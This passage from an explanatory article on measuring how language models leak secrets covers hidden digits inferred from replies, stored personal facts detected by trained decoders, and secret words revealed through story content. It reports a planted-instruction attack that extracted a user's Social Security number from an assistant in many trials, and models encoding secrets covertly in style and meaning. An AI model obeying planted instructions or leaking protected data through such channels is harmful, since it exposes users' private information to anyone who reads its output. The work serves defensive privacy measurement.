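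This score is the decoder's error, which combines the uncertainty that the channel leaves with the decoder's own mistakes. The lowest score for Claude Opus 4.6 at two digits is 2.06 bits, even though a decoder named both digits correctly every time. A decoder can rank the right digit first while giving it a probability of only about one half, which adds about 1 bit per digit to the score. If the replies always determine the secret, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits, and the leak is all 6.64 bits instead of the 4.58 that the score suggests. The score therefore understates leakage. With some wordings of the instruction, the score for GPT-5.4 nano was more than 10 bits. No channel can leave that much uncertainty about a two-digit number, because seeing a reply cannot on average raise it above the initial 6.64 bits.

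The success rates have the opposite problem, because each is the best result over 18 kinds of request and several decoders. Choosing the best request makes sense for an observer who can ask whatever they like, and a defender should plan for that observer. But someone who only receives an email the model wrote can't choose the request. At two digits, requests for lists and grids of numbers leaked most, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. Picking the highest of many noisy results also inflates the rates somewhat.

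Ordinary requests looked less safe in another experiment. Fairoze and colleagues paired 178 real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with a single-digit secret. They deleted every digit from the replies, so a decoder could use only features such as length, style and meaning. It still identified the secret 61 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10 percent by chance. The test had only 80 cases per model, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets performed near chance.

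### Personal facts and stolen identifiers

Privacy benchmarks for assistants often use a second language model to judge whether a reply gives away something it should not. Such a judge can find only what the text states or implies. Fairoze and colleagues compared one with a trained decoder on personal facts that an assistant had stored about a user, such as health conditions and financial events. Each had to decide from Claude Opus 4.6's reply to a routine task whether a particular fact was in the context.

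| | Finds a fact that is present | Wrongly reports an absent fact | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Judge that reads only the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

When a fact is equally likely to be present or absent, the decoder is right 66 percent of the time and the judge 53 percent. The decoder's lead shrinks when false alarms must be rare. If each may wrongly report at most 2.4 percent of absent facts, the decoder finds 14 percent of those present and the judge 8.2 percent. At that limit, if a fact has a 10 percent prior probability of being present, a positive answer from the decoder is correct 39 percent of the time and one from the judge 28 percent.

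In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an email to a performance review committee about a user's productivity. The decoder correctly reported that the model's context mentioned two books about adoption, although the email didn't mention them. One such success is weak evidence because the decoder also reports nearly a third of absent facts as present. The averages are better evidence, but they cover 15 facts from one invented user's profile, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about other people's memories.

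An observer who can plant instructions in the text a model reads can change the channel. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on a personal assistant whose files contained a nine-digit Social Security number. The assistant never revealed the number when asked directly. With planted instructions, the researchers recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the number out openly in 69 trials, which a simple filter could catch, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

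All eight models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and no comparable measurements seem to have appeared for models released since. Fairoze and colleagues suspect that more capable models leak more, because they more closely follow instructions to protect a value. Their evidence across companies is thin, since it rests on a correlation between leakage and a public ranking of chatbots that loses statistical significance if either of two models is removed.

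### Secret words in stories

An earlier experiment found a similar leak with words instead of numbers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a model given "violin" wrote about a stringed instrument and a bow. A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one whose author had been given a particular secret word. For five of the seven models, it was right 64 to 79 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

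The guesser was right only 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.4 and 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models were instructed to avoid anything associated with the secret word, the guesser's accuracy fell well below chance for six of the seven, including 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4. Under this instruction, Claude Opus 4.6, with "patience" as its secret word, wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway.

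A rate far below 50 percent is still a leak, because an observer who knows the channel can reverse every answer and be right 91.2 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.82. The strongest result for the milder instruction was 79.3 percent, an advantage of 0.59. By this measure, the stricter instruction to hide the word made the stories more revealing. But it protected the word much better against an observer who has to name it without a list of candidates. Successful guesses within 20 tries fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2.

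The evidence is weaker than 420 comparisons per model would normally provide, because they all reuse the same 15 stories, and a few odd stories could shift the result. The pattern held for two other word lists, although random ordinary nouns leaked less. Within a family of models, larger ones seemed to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights leaked nothing detectable, but the guesser was right 84 percent of the time on a version with 70 billion.

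Short jokes leaked nothing measurable. Claude Opus 4.6 told one of the same two jokes for each of the 15 secret words, and its choice between them seemed to depend little on the word. If it only ever told those two jokes, the counting bound would limit the leak to a factor of 2. A story requires many choices of setting, character and event, and the secret can affect each one.

### Bits per query

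Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found across seven language models that the number of queries an adaptive attack needs is roughly inversely proportional to the mutual information between each reply and the attacker's target. A designer can use this relation to set a limit on leakage, but Smith's objection to Shannon measures still applies, because an average in bits does not determine how likely an observer is to succeed.

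Suppose a model's context holds a random 64-bit key. One service prints the key in one reply out of 1,000 and otherwise reveals nothing, so it leaks 0.064 bits per reply. A second service always answers the same yes/no question about the key and is right 65 percent of the time. Its first reply leaks slightly more, about 0.066 bits. After 1,000 replies, an observer of the first service has a 63 percent chance of having seen the whole key. An observer of the second knows one bit almost for certain and still has 2⁶³ possible keys left.

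Bits work well when an observer combines many replies that each add a little evidence, for example to tell two stored facts apart. For keys, card numbers and medical records, a more useful measure is the chance that the secret comes out within a stated number of replies, which Hayes and colleagues calculate for training passages. Over ten replies, the first service has a 1 percent chance of revealing the key, while the second leaves it practically as hard to guess as before.
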